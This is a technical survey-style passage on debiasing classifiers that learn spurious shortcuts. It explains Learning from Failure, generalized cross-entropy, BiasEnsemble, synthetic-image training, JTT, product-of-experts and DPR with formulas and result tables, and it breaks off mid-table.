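Random wrong labels have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising each one. The analogy with bias-conflicting images fails here, because digit shape correctly predicts the labels of all 600 of them, as well as those of the 59,400 bias-aligned images. A network can therefore fit the bias-conflicting images by learning a general rule, which the theory of uniform noise does not account for.

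### What GCE adds to LfF

Nam and colleagues tested how much GCE contributes by training the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead and leaving the rest of LfF unchanged. The table shows the debiased network's accuracy, averaged over three runs, when 99% of the training images are bias-aligned.

| Dataset | Test images | Ordinary training | LfF, first network trained with CE | LfF, first network trained with GCE |
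|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Unbiased | 50.34% | 49.90% | 74.01% |
| Colored MNIST | Bias-conflicting | 44.83% | 44.44% | 74.19% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Unbiased | 22.72% | 25.15% | 41.37% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Bias-conflicting | 14.24% | 17.21% | 39.55% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | Unbiased | 20.71% | 22.90% | 41.29% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | Bias-conflicting | 12.11% | 14.89% | 40.84% |

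Without GCE, LfF gains nothing on Colored MNIST and two or three percentage points on Corrupted CIFAR-10. This is expected because two networks trained on the same images with the same loss function will have high losses on the same ones. The weight compares the two networks' losses, so it is near one half for every example, and the second network trains almost as if the examples were unweighted.

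On Colored MNIST, both an ordinary network and the GCE-trained first network quickly reach 100% accuracy on bias-aligned images. On bias-conflicting images, the ordinary network climbs to about 50%, while the GCE-trained one stays close to random guessing.

These experiments used only one value of q, 0.7, which Nam and colleagues took from Zhang and Sabuncu without tuning. The shortcuts were also artificial and very easy to learn.

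### Other losses and early stopping

The same reviewer asked why Nam and colleagues had not used focal loss, since many losses treat confident and unconfident predictions differently. Focal loss emphasises hard examples, so it would push the first network in the wrong direction, toward the bias-conflicting examples. For the colour-only network at probability 0.9, the 1% of examples that are bias-conflicting would supply 79% of the pull under focal loss with γ = 2, compared with 9.1% under CE and 0.5% under GCE.

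Some alternatives to GCE do make the first network rely on the shortcut. *FACTS* (2023) limits the network's capacity so that it can fit only the bias-aligned images with high confidence. Ranking the images from lowest to highest by the probability the network assigns to their labels then puts the likely bias-conflicting ones first.

The reviewer also suggested stopping the first network's training early. Networks tend to learn an easy shortcut first, so one stopped at the right moment should have learned the colours and little else. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023) gave this idea some theoretical support in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, where they proved that a network's outputs early in training separate the examples that contain the shortcut from the rest. Their method, SPARE, is one of the two that Qiu and colleagues found unreliable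 when the shortcut was not much simpler than the target attribute.

Early stopping is hard to time in practice, and *Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) gives two reasons why it is not good enough. People normally decide when to stop by checking a validation set, but here that set would need labels for the shortcut, which LfF is meant to do without. Stopping after one or two epochs avoids the need for labels, but the network has not yet fully learned the shortcut and still gets some bias-aligned images wrong. These images are so common that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. If the first network misclassified 2% of the bias-aligned images in Colored MNIST, that would be 1,188 images, about twice the number of bias-conflicting images in the whole training set.

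*Say My Name* (2024) gives a rule for choosing the moment without shortcut labels. It selects the training step at which the network is most confident in its wrong answers, on the reasoning that a confident mistake is a sign of a learned shortcut. The rule needs no labelled validation set, but it still assumes that such a moment exists.

### When the biased network memorises the exceptions

LfF trains its first network for as long as the second, without early stopping, which gives the first network time to fit the bias-conflicting images despite GCE.

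Hu and colleagues measured this on two datasets with two shortcuts each. In their version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise a smile, and the shortcuts are gender and age. In UrbanCars, the task is to distinguish city cars from country cars, and the shortcuts are the background and a second object in the picture. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images.

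One network was trained with CE and another with GCE, each for 30 epochs, and the error rate on the training images was measured after each epoch. Errors on the bias-conflicting images fell steadily with both losses. With CE on CelebA, they were close to zero by the end. By then, bias-conflicting images have the same low loss as bias-aligned ones, so LfF can no longer use the loss to decide which images to emphasise.

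The choice of loss made almost no difference on new images. The CE-trained network classified 68.5% of the bias-conflicting CelebA test images correctly, and the GCE-trained one 68.4%. On UrbanCars, they scored 49.6% and 49.9%. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, GCE kept the first network near chance. A likely reason is that colour is far easier to learn than digit shape, whereas gender and age are not so much easier to learn than a smile. The network would then start to fit the bias-conflicting examples before the loop can suppress them.

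GCE can even speed up this process once it has begun. When the network starts to recognise a bias-conflicting image, the image's p and its factor p^q both rise. At q = 0.7, the image's pull on the network grows about eightfold as p goes from 0.01 to 0.41, so the same loop that first suppressed the image now helps the network learn it. Zhang and Sabuncu saw a similar limit with wrong labels, where GCE often delayed overfitting without preventing it.

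Hu and colleagues' own method, Echoes, replaces GCE with a stronger rule. The first network trains with weighted CE, and after each epoch the method halves the weight of every image the network misclassifies. After ten misclassifications, an image has less than a thousandth of its original weight. The rule applies only to classes with an error rate below a set threshold, so that images don't lose weight before the network has learned the class. The second network uses the inverse of these weights in place of LfF's score.

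With this rule, the first network's training error on bias-conflicting images stayed high. Worst-group accuracy with Echoes was 58.7% on the smile task, compared with 35.5% for LfF and 36.0% for ordinary training. On UrbanCars it was 48.5%, compared with 35.7% for LfF and 19.2% for ordinary training. However, Echoes had a lower average accuracy over the groups on the smile task, at 69.5% compared with 75.0% for LfF. Because Echoes changes both the first network and the weights for the second, these results don't show how much each change contributed.

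Memorisation may also help identify bias-conflicting examples. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a network on Waterbirds until its training loss was near zero, then blurred every training image and checked whether the predicted class changed. The idea is that blurring changes a memorised prediction, which depends on fine details, but not one based on a general rule. The prediction changed for about 70% of the images in the two bias-conflicting groups, but only 7.3% and 3.5% of those in the two bias-aligned groups.

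When Kumar retrained the network with more emphasis on the images whose predictions had changed, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. If this result holds up, there is no need to find the right moment to stop training. So far it comes from one run on one dataset with one level of blur, and almost two-thirds of the images that the test picked out were bias-aligned.

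### BiasEnsemble: removing the exceptions first

The biased network can lower its loss on the 600 bias-conflicting images either by memorising them or by learning the target attribute from them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* that even a few such images are enough for the network to learn the target attribute.

BFFHQ is a dataset of face photographs in which the target attribute is age and the shortcut is gender, because nearly all the young people in the training set are women and nearly all the older people are men. When 1% of the training images were bias-conflicting, LfF's GCE-trained first network classified 55.84% of the bias-conflicting test images correctly. A network that used only gender would have got none of them right. GCE worked much better on Colored MNIST, where the first network scored 15.02% on the unbiased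 test set, not far above the 10% that a network using only colour would score.

Lee and colleagues also trained a first network with the true shortcut labels to test the effect of making it fully biased. This produced a larger difference between the weights of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, which made the second network more accurate.

They then measured how much the bias-conflicting images in the first network's training set reduce the second network's accuracy. Using the true shortcut labels, they removed some of these images from the first network's training set and trained it with CE, while the second network still trained on everything. As they removed more of the images, the second network's accuracy rose steadily. On BFFHQ it went from 62.10% with all of them present to 73.96% with 60% left and 79.36% with 20% left.

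Removing bias-aligned images as well undid much of the gain. When only 20% of each kind remained, accuracy on BFFHQ fell back to 69.12%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the first network needs plenty of bias-aligned images to learn the shortcut. The proportions may matter just as much, because cutting both kinds equally restores the original 1% share of bias-conflicting images. Hu and colleagues' results also show that a network can learn a shortcut without many images. When trained on a random fifth of their CelebA images, their network still classified 94.4% of the bias-aligned test images correctly, compared with 98.4% when trained on all of them.

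In practice, nobody has the shortcut labels, so Lee and colleagues built a filter called BiasEnsemble that estimates which images to remove:

1. Train a network with GCE for only 1,000 iterations, compared with 50,000 for the main training.
2. Mark each training image as bias-aligned if the network gives its label a probability of at least 0.99, and as bias-conflicting otherwise.
3. Repeat this with five networks that start from different random weights.
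4. Remove every image that at least three of the five networks mark as bias-conflicting.
5. Train LfF's biased network on the remaining images with CE. The debiased network trains on the full set, and the biased network still computes a loss for the removed images so that they can receive weights.

Five networks work better than one because a shortcut such as gender has several visible parts. Lee and colleagues mapped the areas of the face that each network relied on and found that one used mainly the lips, and another the eyebrows and eyes. LfF scored 71.52% on BFFHQ with one network in the filter and 75.08% with five. On Dogs & Cats, where the shortcut is the colour of the animal, the standard deviation between runs fell from 6.63 percentage points with one network to 1.13 with five.

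The table compares these approaches when 1% of the training images are bias-conflicting. The accuracies are averages over five runs, and the test sets for BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats contain only bias-conflicting images.

| Training method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.14% | 60.96% | 48.06% |
| LfF, first network trained with CE | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
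| LfF, first network trained with GCE | 76.81% | 69.24% | 71.72% |
| LfF, first network trained with CE after removing 80% of the exceptions by label | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 81.17% | 75.08% | 81.52% |

The second and third rows repeat the comparison by Nam and colleagues with new datasets and settings, and GCE again makes a large difference. In the fourth row, CE does better still once most of the bias-conflicting examples are removed, so GCE is a partial substitute for removing them. On BFFHQ, the filter raised LfF's accuracy from 69.24% to 75.08%. It also made the first network more biased, as intended, lowering that network's accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 55.84% to 37.96%.

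Lee and colleagues report each run's best test accuracy at any point in training. A user could not pick that point without a labelled unbiased test set, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The comparison between methods is still fair, since the same rule applies to each.

Several checks suggest that the filter itself causes the gain. Training plain LfF for the extra 5,000 iterations that the filter uses gave only 70.70% accuracy on BFFHQ. Averaging the predictions of five biased networks without removing any images gave 69.14%. On Colored MNIST, the same averaging lowered accuracy from 76.81% to 66.73%, because each of the five networks still learned from the exceptions. The exact confidence threshold is not critical, since the filter beat plain LfF on all four datasets at every value from 0.9 to 0.999.

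Results with the filter also address the reviewer's suggestion of early stopping more completely. The filter's networks stop training early, but it works best when they also use GCE. When Lee and colleagues trained them with CE instead, LfF's accuracy was 70.90% on BFFHQ and 71.84% on Dogs & Cats, hardly better than with no filter.

How well the filter works depends on the dataset. It left only 1.42% of the bias-conflicting images in Colored MNIST, but 24.37% of those in BFFHQ. In BAR, a set of photographs of six actions, usually in their typical settings, it left 51.42%. A stricter vote removed nearly all the bias-conflicting images from BFFHQ but also discarded more than 40% of the bias-aligned images, and accuracy dropped to 70.00%.

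### Diffusing DeBias: training on synthetic images

*Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) trains the first network entirely on artificial images generated by a diffusion model, because the network cannot memorise real images it has never seen. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from real images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image in many small steps.

The diffusion model is trained on the biased dataset and its class labels. When it generates an image of a water bird, the background is usually water, as it is in most of the training images of water birds. Developers of image generators normally regard this as a fault, but it helps here because the first network in LfF is meant to rely on the shortcut.

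A setting called guidance strength, w, controls how closely the images follow the class label. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the image twice, once with the label and once without it. It then uses

estimated noise = (1 + w) × estimate with label − w × estimate without label

A larger w makes the images more typical of their class and less varied. In a biased dataset, a typical image includes the shortcut.

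In their main experiments, Ciranni and colleagues train the first network on 1,000 synthetic images per class, using ordinary CE instead of GCE. They then freeze it and use it only to compute losses on the real images. In one version of the method, they put these losses directly into LfF's weighting formula. In the other, they use the first network to sort the real images into groups, then train the final network with group DRO, a separate method that aims to improve performance on the group where the network performs worst.

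The table shows the results, averaged over three runs for the two new versions. In this version of BFFHQ, only 0.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | LfF | Synthetic images with LfF's weighting | Synthetic images with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 62.60% | 78.00% | 91.56% | 90.81% |
| BAR, average accuracy | 51.85% | 62.98% | 72.81% | 70.40% |
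| BFFHQ, bias-conflicting accuracy | 60.13% | 62.97% | 70.93% | 74.67% |

On Waterbirds, the version with LfF's weighting matches group DRO trained with the true shortcut labels, which scored 91.40%. The gains over plain LfF are large, but they don't isolate the effect of synthetic images. The new first network is a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the LfF figures for BAR come from Nam and colleagues' 2020 paper. A direct test would train the same DenseNet on the real images. *Diffusing DeBias* reports on its project website that synthetic images work significantly better than real ones for this purpose, but gives no figures there.

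Ciranni and colleagues also varied the settings of the version with LfF's weighting on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 84.42% with 100 synthetic images in total, 90.03% with 200 and 91.56% with 2,000, so a few hundred images provide most of the benefit. Guidance strength, w, had a less regular effect. Accuracy was highest at w = 1, at 91.56%, and ranged from 87.07% to 89.87% at the other four settings between 0 and 5. Matching group DRO therefore depends on choosing w well, but every setting beat plain LfF's 78.00%.

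The first network reportedly identified bias-aligned and bias-conflicting training images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. Both figures are lower than the accuracy of calling every image bias-aligned, which would be right about 95% of the time on Waterbirds and 99.5% on BFFHQ. A weighting scheme can still work with many such errors, since giving a bias-aligned image too much weight does little harm if the second network also trains on enough bias-conflicting images.

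Ciranni and colleagues checked for side effects by applying the method to ordinary CIFAR-10, which has no added shortcut. Accuracy was 83.87%, compared with 83.26% for ordinary training.

Training the first network on synthetic images prevents it from memorising the real bias-conflicting images, but it may still learn the target attribute. If 5% of the real images are bias-conflicting, the diffusion model may generate some bias-conflicting images too, and the first network can learn from those. The shortcut was common in the synthetic images, according to two people who inspected them and captions from an automatic program, which suggests that bias-conflicting ones are rare.

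The method also requires a lot of computation. Training the diffusion model on the 19,200 images of BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one GPU, even at a reduced resolution of 64 × 64 pixels, whereas BiasEnsemble increases the number of training iterations by only a tenth. Ciranni and colleagues warn that image quality may drop when the training set is very small.

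## Weighting the second network toward the first network's failures

LfF uses the failures of the biased network, f_B, to change how the debiased network, f_D, trains. It gives each training image a weight by comparing the two networks' cross-entropy losses on that image, then multiplies the image's loss by that weight when it updates f_D. This step doesn't use GCE.

### The relative difficulty score

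Nam and colleagues call the weight the relative difficulty score:

W = CE(f_B) / (CE(f_B) + CE(f_D))

CE(f_B) and CE(f_D) are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on the same image. W lies between 0 and 1. It is 1/2 when both networks fit the image equally well, and it approaches 1 when f_B does much worse than f_D. The formula has no constant to tune because Nam and colleagues wanted the method to need as little human knowledge of the shortcut as possible.

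Early in training, f_B might give the label of a green 3 a probability of 0.99, while f_D gives it 0.6. The losses are 0.010 and 0.511, so W is 0.010/0.521, or about 0.02. For a red 3, f_B might give the correct label 0.02 and f_D might give it 0.3. The losses are 3.91 and 1.20, so W is 3.91/5.12, or about 0.76.

The red 3 therefore gets about 40 times the weight of the green one. If these two images were typical of the 99% version of Colored MNIST, the weighting would raise the bias-conflicting images' share of the pull on f_D from 1.7% to 41%.

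The weight W uses cross-entropy for f_B, even though f_B trains with GCE. GCE has an upper limit, so f_B's GCE loss on the red 3 would be only 1.34, and using it in the formula would lower W from 0.76 to 0.53.

The published update rule doesn't specify whether W is held constant in the gradient calculation. Calling it a weight suggests that it is, in which case W multiplies the image's gradient. If the gradient also passed through W, the factor would be W², because f_D's loss also appears in W's denominator. The gap between the red and green 3 would then grow from 40-fold to almost 1,600-fold, so anyone reimplementing the method should settle this first.

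### The training procedure

The full method runs as follows:

1. Initialise f_B and f_D.
2. Draw a random batch of training images.
3. Update f_B on the batch with unweighted GCE, using q = 0.7.
4. Compute W for each image from the two networks' cross-entropy losses.
5. Update f_D on the same batch with cross-entropy, multiplying each image's loss by its W.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until training ends, then discard f_B.

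Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, but the finished classifier costs no more to run, since only f_D remains.

An image's loss can change sharply from one epoch to the next, so Nam and colleagues compute W from an exponential moving average of each loss, with a decay of 0.7. Under the usual definition, the new average is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the latest loss. Suppose f_D's loss on the red 3 drops from 1.20 to 0.11 in one epoch. The average falls only to 0.87, so W rises from 0.76 to 0.82, whereas it would rise to 0.97 without averaging.

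Training uses a batch size of 256 and the same q and decay for every dataset. ResNets are a standard family of image networks, and the number in the name is the number of layers.

| Dataset | Network | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected, three hidden layers of 100 units | 100 | 0.001 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 200 | 0.001 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18, pretrained | 50 | 0.0001 |
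| BAR | ResNet-18, pretrained | 90 | 0.0001 |

### How the weights change during training

At the start, both networks predict at about chance, so every image has a weight of about 1/2 and f_D trains much like an ordinary network. The weights separate once f_B starts to learn colour and f_D lags behind f_B on the green 3s.

The next table shows what happens if f_D improves while f_B stays at its values from the worked examples, 0.99 on the green 3 and 0.02 on the red 3.

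| Probability f_D gives to the label | W for the green 3 | W for the red 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.019 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.087 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.997 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.9997 |

The red 3 keeps a high weight after f_D has learned it, as intended. But the green 3's weight rises too, because W depends on how well each network fits the image relative to the other, and f_D's fit is approaching the first network's. When f_D gives both labels a probability of 0.99, the red 3 has only twice as much influence on f_D's training as the green one. With 99 bias-aligned images for every bias-conflicting one, the bias-conflicting share of that influence is back down to about 2%.

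A biased network that keeps a lower loss than the second network on the easy images prevents this. If f_B gave the green 3 a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the green 3's weight would be about 0.01 and the bias-conflicting share would be about half. GCE helps because its best colour-only solution is far more confident than cross-entropy's.

W also becomes unstable when both losses are tiny. Suppose f_B gives an image's label a probability of 0.9999 and f_D gives it 0.99999. The losses are about 0.0001 and 0.00001, so W is 0.91. If the two probabilities were swapped, W would be 0.09, a tenfold change in weight even though both networks fit the image almost perfectly in either case. If rounding makes both losses exactly zero, W is undefined, so an implementation needs a small constant in the denominator.

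The damage is limited because f_D's gradient on such an image is close to zero whatever the weight. There is still some damage because Adam scales its steps to recent gradients, so small gradients still move the network when all the gradients are small. The moving average smooths out brief jumps in W, but it doesn't help if both losses stay near zero.

### Why LfF uses two networks

The reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper who suggested focal loss and early stopping also asked why the method needs two networks. A single network's confidence already distinguishes easy images from hard ones, so the network could weight its own training, for example by multiplying each image's loss by 1 − p.

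That would work only briefly. A red 3 at p = 0.3 would have a weight of 0.7. Once the network had learned the image and reached p = 0.9, the weight would fall to 0.1, the same as for a green 3 at p = 0.9, so the bias-conflicting image would no longer get extra emphasis. In LfF, the same improvement raises the red 3's weight from 0.76 to 0.97, because f_B still gets the image wrong. LfF loses this advantage if f_B memorises the bias-conflicting images, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

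*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on this point. Its method, JTT, is a simpler relative of LfF. JTT trains a network with ordinary cross-entropy for a limited number of epochs and lists the training examples the network misclassifies. It then trains a new network on a dataset that contains each of these examples λ times and every other example once. The list, called the error set, normally stays fixed.

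In a variant of JTT on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues replaced the error set every K epochs with the current mistakes of the network they were training, and retuned the other settings for each K. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% at K = 50 and 86.8% at K = 30, close to the 86.7% of standard JTT, but fell to 72.1% at K = 20 and 77.1% at K = 10. Ordinary training scored 72.6%, so frequent updates removed most of JTT's advantage over it.

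At every step, CVaR DRO trains on the fraction of examples with the highest loss under the current network. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.9%. Water birds on land, the group that ordinary training handles worst, make up about 1% of the training set and 19% of JTT's error set. Their share of the examples CVaR DRO selected varied between 1% and 10% during training. At some points it selected only a fifth of the water birds on land, whereas JTT's error set contained almost nine-tenths of them.

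Liu and colleagues also object that LfF's alternating updates to two networks tend to make training unstable. Their experiment doesn't test this objection, because it takes the errors from the network being trained, while LfF takes them mainly from a separate network that GCE makes slower to learn bias-conflicting examples.

### The results from 2020

Nam and colleagues compared LfF with several methods that need more information about the shortcut, including group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). Group DRO divides the training set into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value, and minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

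group DRO loss = maximum over groups g of (1/n_g) × (sum of the losses in g)

where n_g is the number of examples in group g. Forming the groups requires a shortcut label for every training image. Researchers therefore often treat group DRO as an upper limit on what methods without such labels can achieve.

The table shows unbiased test accuracy, averaged over three runs, as the share of bias-aligned training images rises.

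| Dataset | Method | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Ordinary training | 77.63% | 62.29% | 50.34% | 35.34% |
| | LfF | 85.39% | 80.48% | 74.01% | 63.39% |
| | Group DRO | 84.50% | 76.30% | 71.33% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Ordinary training | 45.24% | 30.21% | 22.72% | 17.93% |
| | LfF | 59.95% | 49.43% | 41.37% | 31.66% |
| | Group DRO | 53.15% | 40.19% | 32.11% | 29.26% |
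| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | Ordinary training | 41.27% | 28.29% | 20.71% | 17.37% |
| | LfF | 58.57% | 48.75% | 41.29% | 34.11% |
| | Group DRO | 57.92% | 46.12% | 39.57% | 34.25% |

LfF beats ordinary training in every column. On Colored MNIST, its lead grows from 8 percentage points to 28 as bias-conflicting images become rarer. But when 99% of training images are bias-aligned, it recovers only about half of the accuracy lost to the colour shortcut on Colored MNIST, and about a third of the accuracy lost on the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10.

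LfF also matches or beats group DRO throughout, even though group DRO is given the shortcut labels. Group size may be part of the reason. Colored MNIST has 100 groups, one for each pairing of ten digits and ten colours. When 99% of the images are bias-aligned, each bias-conflicting group has about seven images, compared with about 5,900 in each bias-aligned group. A network can easily memorise seven images, and their training loss is then low even if the network has not learned to recognise the digit.

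LfF and group DRO scored closer together on real photographs. Nam and colleagues trained networks on CelebA to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut, and averaged the accuracy over the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Ordinary training scored 70.25%, LfF 84.24% and group DRO 85.43%. On the bias-conflicting combinations, accuracy rose from 52.52% with ordinary training to 81.24% with LfF.

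LfF helped much less when the task was to recognise heavy make-up, with gender again the shortcut. Unbiased accuracy rose from 62.00% to 66.20%, and bias-conflicting accuracy from 33.75% to 45.48%. Group DRO had higher bias-conflicting accuracy (50.24%) but lower unbiased accuracy (64.88%). Nam and colleagues attribute this to Group DRO's objective, which targets the worst group rather than the average.

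Learning from Failure also introduced BAR, a dataset of six actions, to test LfF on a naturally occurring shortcut. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers sorted photographs by whether the action took place in its typical setting, such as a rock wall for climbing. The training set contained 1,941 typical images, and the test set contained 654 atypical ones. Ordinary training scored 51.85%, ReBias, an earlier method that also works without shortcut labels, scored 59.74%, and LfF scored 62.98%.

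The gain on BAR is harder to explain than the others, because the training set contains almost no bias-conflicting images by design. Nam and colleagues suggest that LfF helps by emphasising the relatively hard training images. These might be photographs where the setting is less obvious, so the network has to rely on the action. The result is also less certain, since the standard deviation over three runs was 5.92 points for ordinary training and 2.76 for LfF.

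### Upsampling the error set

A year later, Liu and colleagues compared LfF with JTT on two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is that contradictions often contain words like "not". In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of particular demographic groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy after tuning every method on a validation set with shortcut labels.

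| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Group DRO clearly beats LfF here, which suggests that LfF's lead in 2020 depended on the artificial datasets with their many tiny groups. JTT also beats LfF on all four datasets without GCE or a second loss in the weight. This doesn't show that GCE is unnecessary, because JTT uses early stopping to prevent its first network from fitting the bias-conflicting examples, and Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point using the shortcut labels. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when they stopped after 40 to 60 epochs and worse when they stopped earlier or later.

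JTT's error set also includes many bias-aligned examples. Based on the published rates, more than half of the Waterbirds error set consists of water birds on water. The network misclassifies them because water birds make up only 23% of the training images. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's gain comes from correcting class imbalance and has little to do with the background.

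In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy barely changed, at 86%. This suggests that the first network's errors were useful because of the proportion of each group among them, and that which individual images it got wrong made little difference.

### Combining the two networks' predictions

LfF and JTT change how much each example counts. Several earlier methods instead combine the biased model's prediction with the main model's during training, then drop the biased model. Most came from language tasks, where researchers knew the shortcut and could build a model that used only that shortcut.

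RUBi (2019) was one of these, designed for answering questions about images. Its biased model receives only the question. RUBi converts that model's output into a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies the main model's scores by the mask. If the question alone points to the right answer, the mask raises that answer's score relative to the others, so the loss is small and the main model learns little from the example. The loss is large if the question points to a wrong answer.

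A product of experts multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each class and rescales the results to add up to one. Training lowers the cross-entropy of this combined prediction. To compare it with LfF, take the worked examples again and pretend that there are only two classes:

- For the green 3, f_B gives the label 0.99 and f_D gives it 0.6. The combined probability is 0.993, so the pull on f_D is 0.007.
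- For the red 3, f_B gives the label 0.02 and f_D gives it 0.3. The combined probability is 0.009, so the pull is 0.99.

With LfF, the pulls are 0.008 and 0.54, close to those under the product of experts. The methods diverge once f_D has learned the red 3. When f_D gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, that image's pull is only 0.01 under LfF but still 0.33 under the product of experts, because f_D has to outweigh f_B's confident wrong answer before the combined loss becomes small. LearnedMixin, another method from 2019, reduces this effect by learning how much weight to give the biased model on each example.

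Another reviewer asked how LfF's rule compared with these, so Nam and colleagues kept their GCE-trained f_B and replaced W with RUBi's mask. On Colored MNIST at 99%, unbiased accuracy was 52.41% with the mask, compared with 50.34% for ordinary training and 74.01% for LfF. Across the four levels of bias, the mask gained between 0.6 and 2.6 points over ordinary training. They conclude that reweighting generally works better than changing predictions or scores, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one rule on one dataset. The reviewer also wanted to see LearnedMixin tested.

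A recent study of language inference also uses the name product of experts, but its rule is a weight. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, worked with SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is the same as in MultiNLI. The biased model sees only the second sentence of each pair, where a word like "nobody" suggests a contradiction. Each example then gets the weight

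weight = 1 / (c^λ + ε)

where c is the highest probability that the biased model gives to any class, λ is 1.5 and ε is a small constant.

Mathew's rule does not use the label. It gives more weight to examples on which the biased model is unsure. If the biased model is 90% sure of a contradiction, the example gets the same low weight whether or not its label is "contradiction". LfF would give the example a high weight if its label disagreed, because it would then be bias-conflicting.

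The effect was modest. The trained model's accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, and its agreement with the biased model fell from 49.85% to 45.00% of test examples. On 150 test examples with negations and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples. The choice of λ is based on a simulated comparison and earlier work. The reported weights also differ tenfold between biased-model confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, although the formula gives a factor of 3.7. The study is therefore weak evidence about product-of-experts training in general.

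### Resampling by disagreement

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, kept LfF's biased network but replaced its score. Their method, DPR, begins with a goal similar to group DRO's, to minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worse, but it uses only two groups, the bias-aligned and the bias-conflicting examples.

As long as that is the bias-conflicting group, the goal amounts to weighting each example by the probability that it is bias-conflicting. This probability is unknown without shortcut labels, so DPR estimates it as 1 − p, where p is the probability that a GCE-trained biased network assigns to the example's label. DPR trains this network first and freezes it, then draws training examples for f_D with probability proportional to 1 − p.

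In the worked example, 1 − p is 0.01 for the green 3 and 0.98 for the red 3. If these were typical of the 99% version of Colored MNIST, about half the images in each batch would be bias-conflicting. The proportion stays the same however well f_D learns, because f_D's loss isn't in the formula.

The table shows how much more strongly the red 3 affects f_D's training than the green 3 does under each rule. In the last column, f_D gives each image's label a probability of 0.99, and f_B has not changed.

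| Rule | Early in training | After f_D has learned both images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.75 times | Equal |
| LfF's score | 69 times | 2 times |
| JTT with 50 copies | 88 times | 50 times |
| DPR's sampling | 172 times | 98 times |
| Product of experts, two classes | 148 times | About 3,200 times |

A larger ratio isn't always better, because f_D then trains on the same few hundred images again and again. DisEnt, a 2021 method that Han and colleagues call DFA, deals with this repetition by creating new combinations of features. It keeps LfF's GCE loss and score, but uses them to train two encoders, one for the shortcut and one for the target attribute. It then pairs the target features of one image with the shortcut features of another. Combining the shape of a green 3 with the colour of a red 7 produces the features of a red 3 without another picture of one.

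Han and colleagues compared these methods over three runs, taking most of the figures for other methods from an earlier paper. They report accuracy on an unbiased test set for Colored MNIST and on bias-conflicting images for the other two datasets. In this version of BFFHQ, 0.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting.

| Method | Colored MNIST, 99.5% bias-aligned | BFFHQ | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
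| Ordinary training | 60.94% | 55.93% | 63.15% |
| JTT | 85.84% | 56.13% | 63.62% |
| DisEnt | 94.56% | 66.00% | 64.70% |
| DPR | 97.52% | 76.80% | 66.11% |

Ordinary training scores 63.15% on BAR here, slightly more than LfF scored in 2020, and both papers used a pretrained ResNet-18. BAR can evidently be much easier under different training settings. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) also found, in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another.

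DPR's lead was widest on a harder version of the digit task with seven shortcuts, including the colours and shapes of other objects in the image. Each shortcut matched the digit in 90% of the training images. Ordinary training, JTT and DisEnt all scored between 25% and 26%, while DPR scored 62.21% and PGD, which weights images by the size of their gradients, scored 61.38%.

DPR's sampling rule accounts for only part of its success. Han and colleagues also start f_D as a copy of the trained biased network, because their derivation requires f_D to do worse on the bias-conflicting group, and a new network does equally badly on both. They also vary the training images with random rotations and changes of colour. Removing these parts shows how much each contributes:

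| Start from the biased network | GCE for the biased network | Varied images | Colored MNIST, 99.5% bias-aligned | BFFHQ, bias-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 66.13% | 54.60% |
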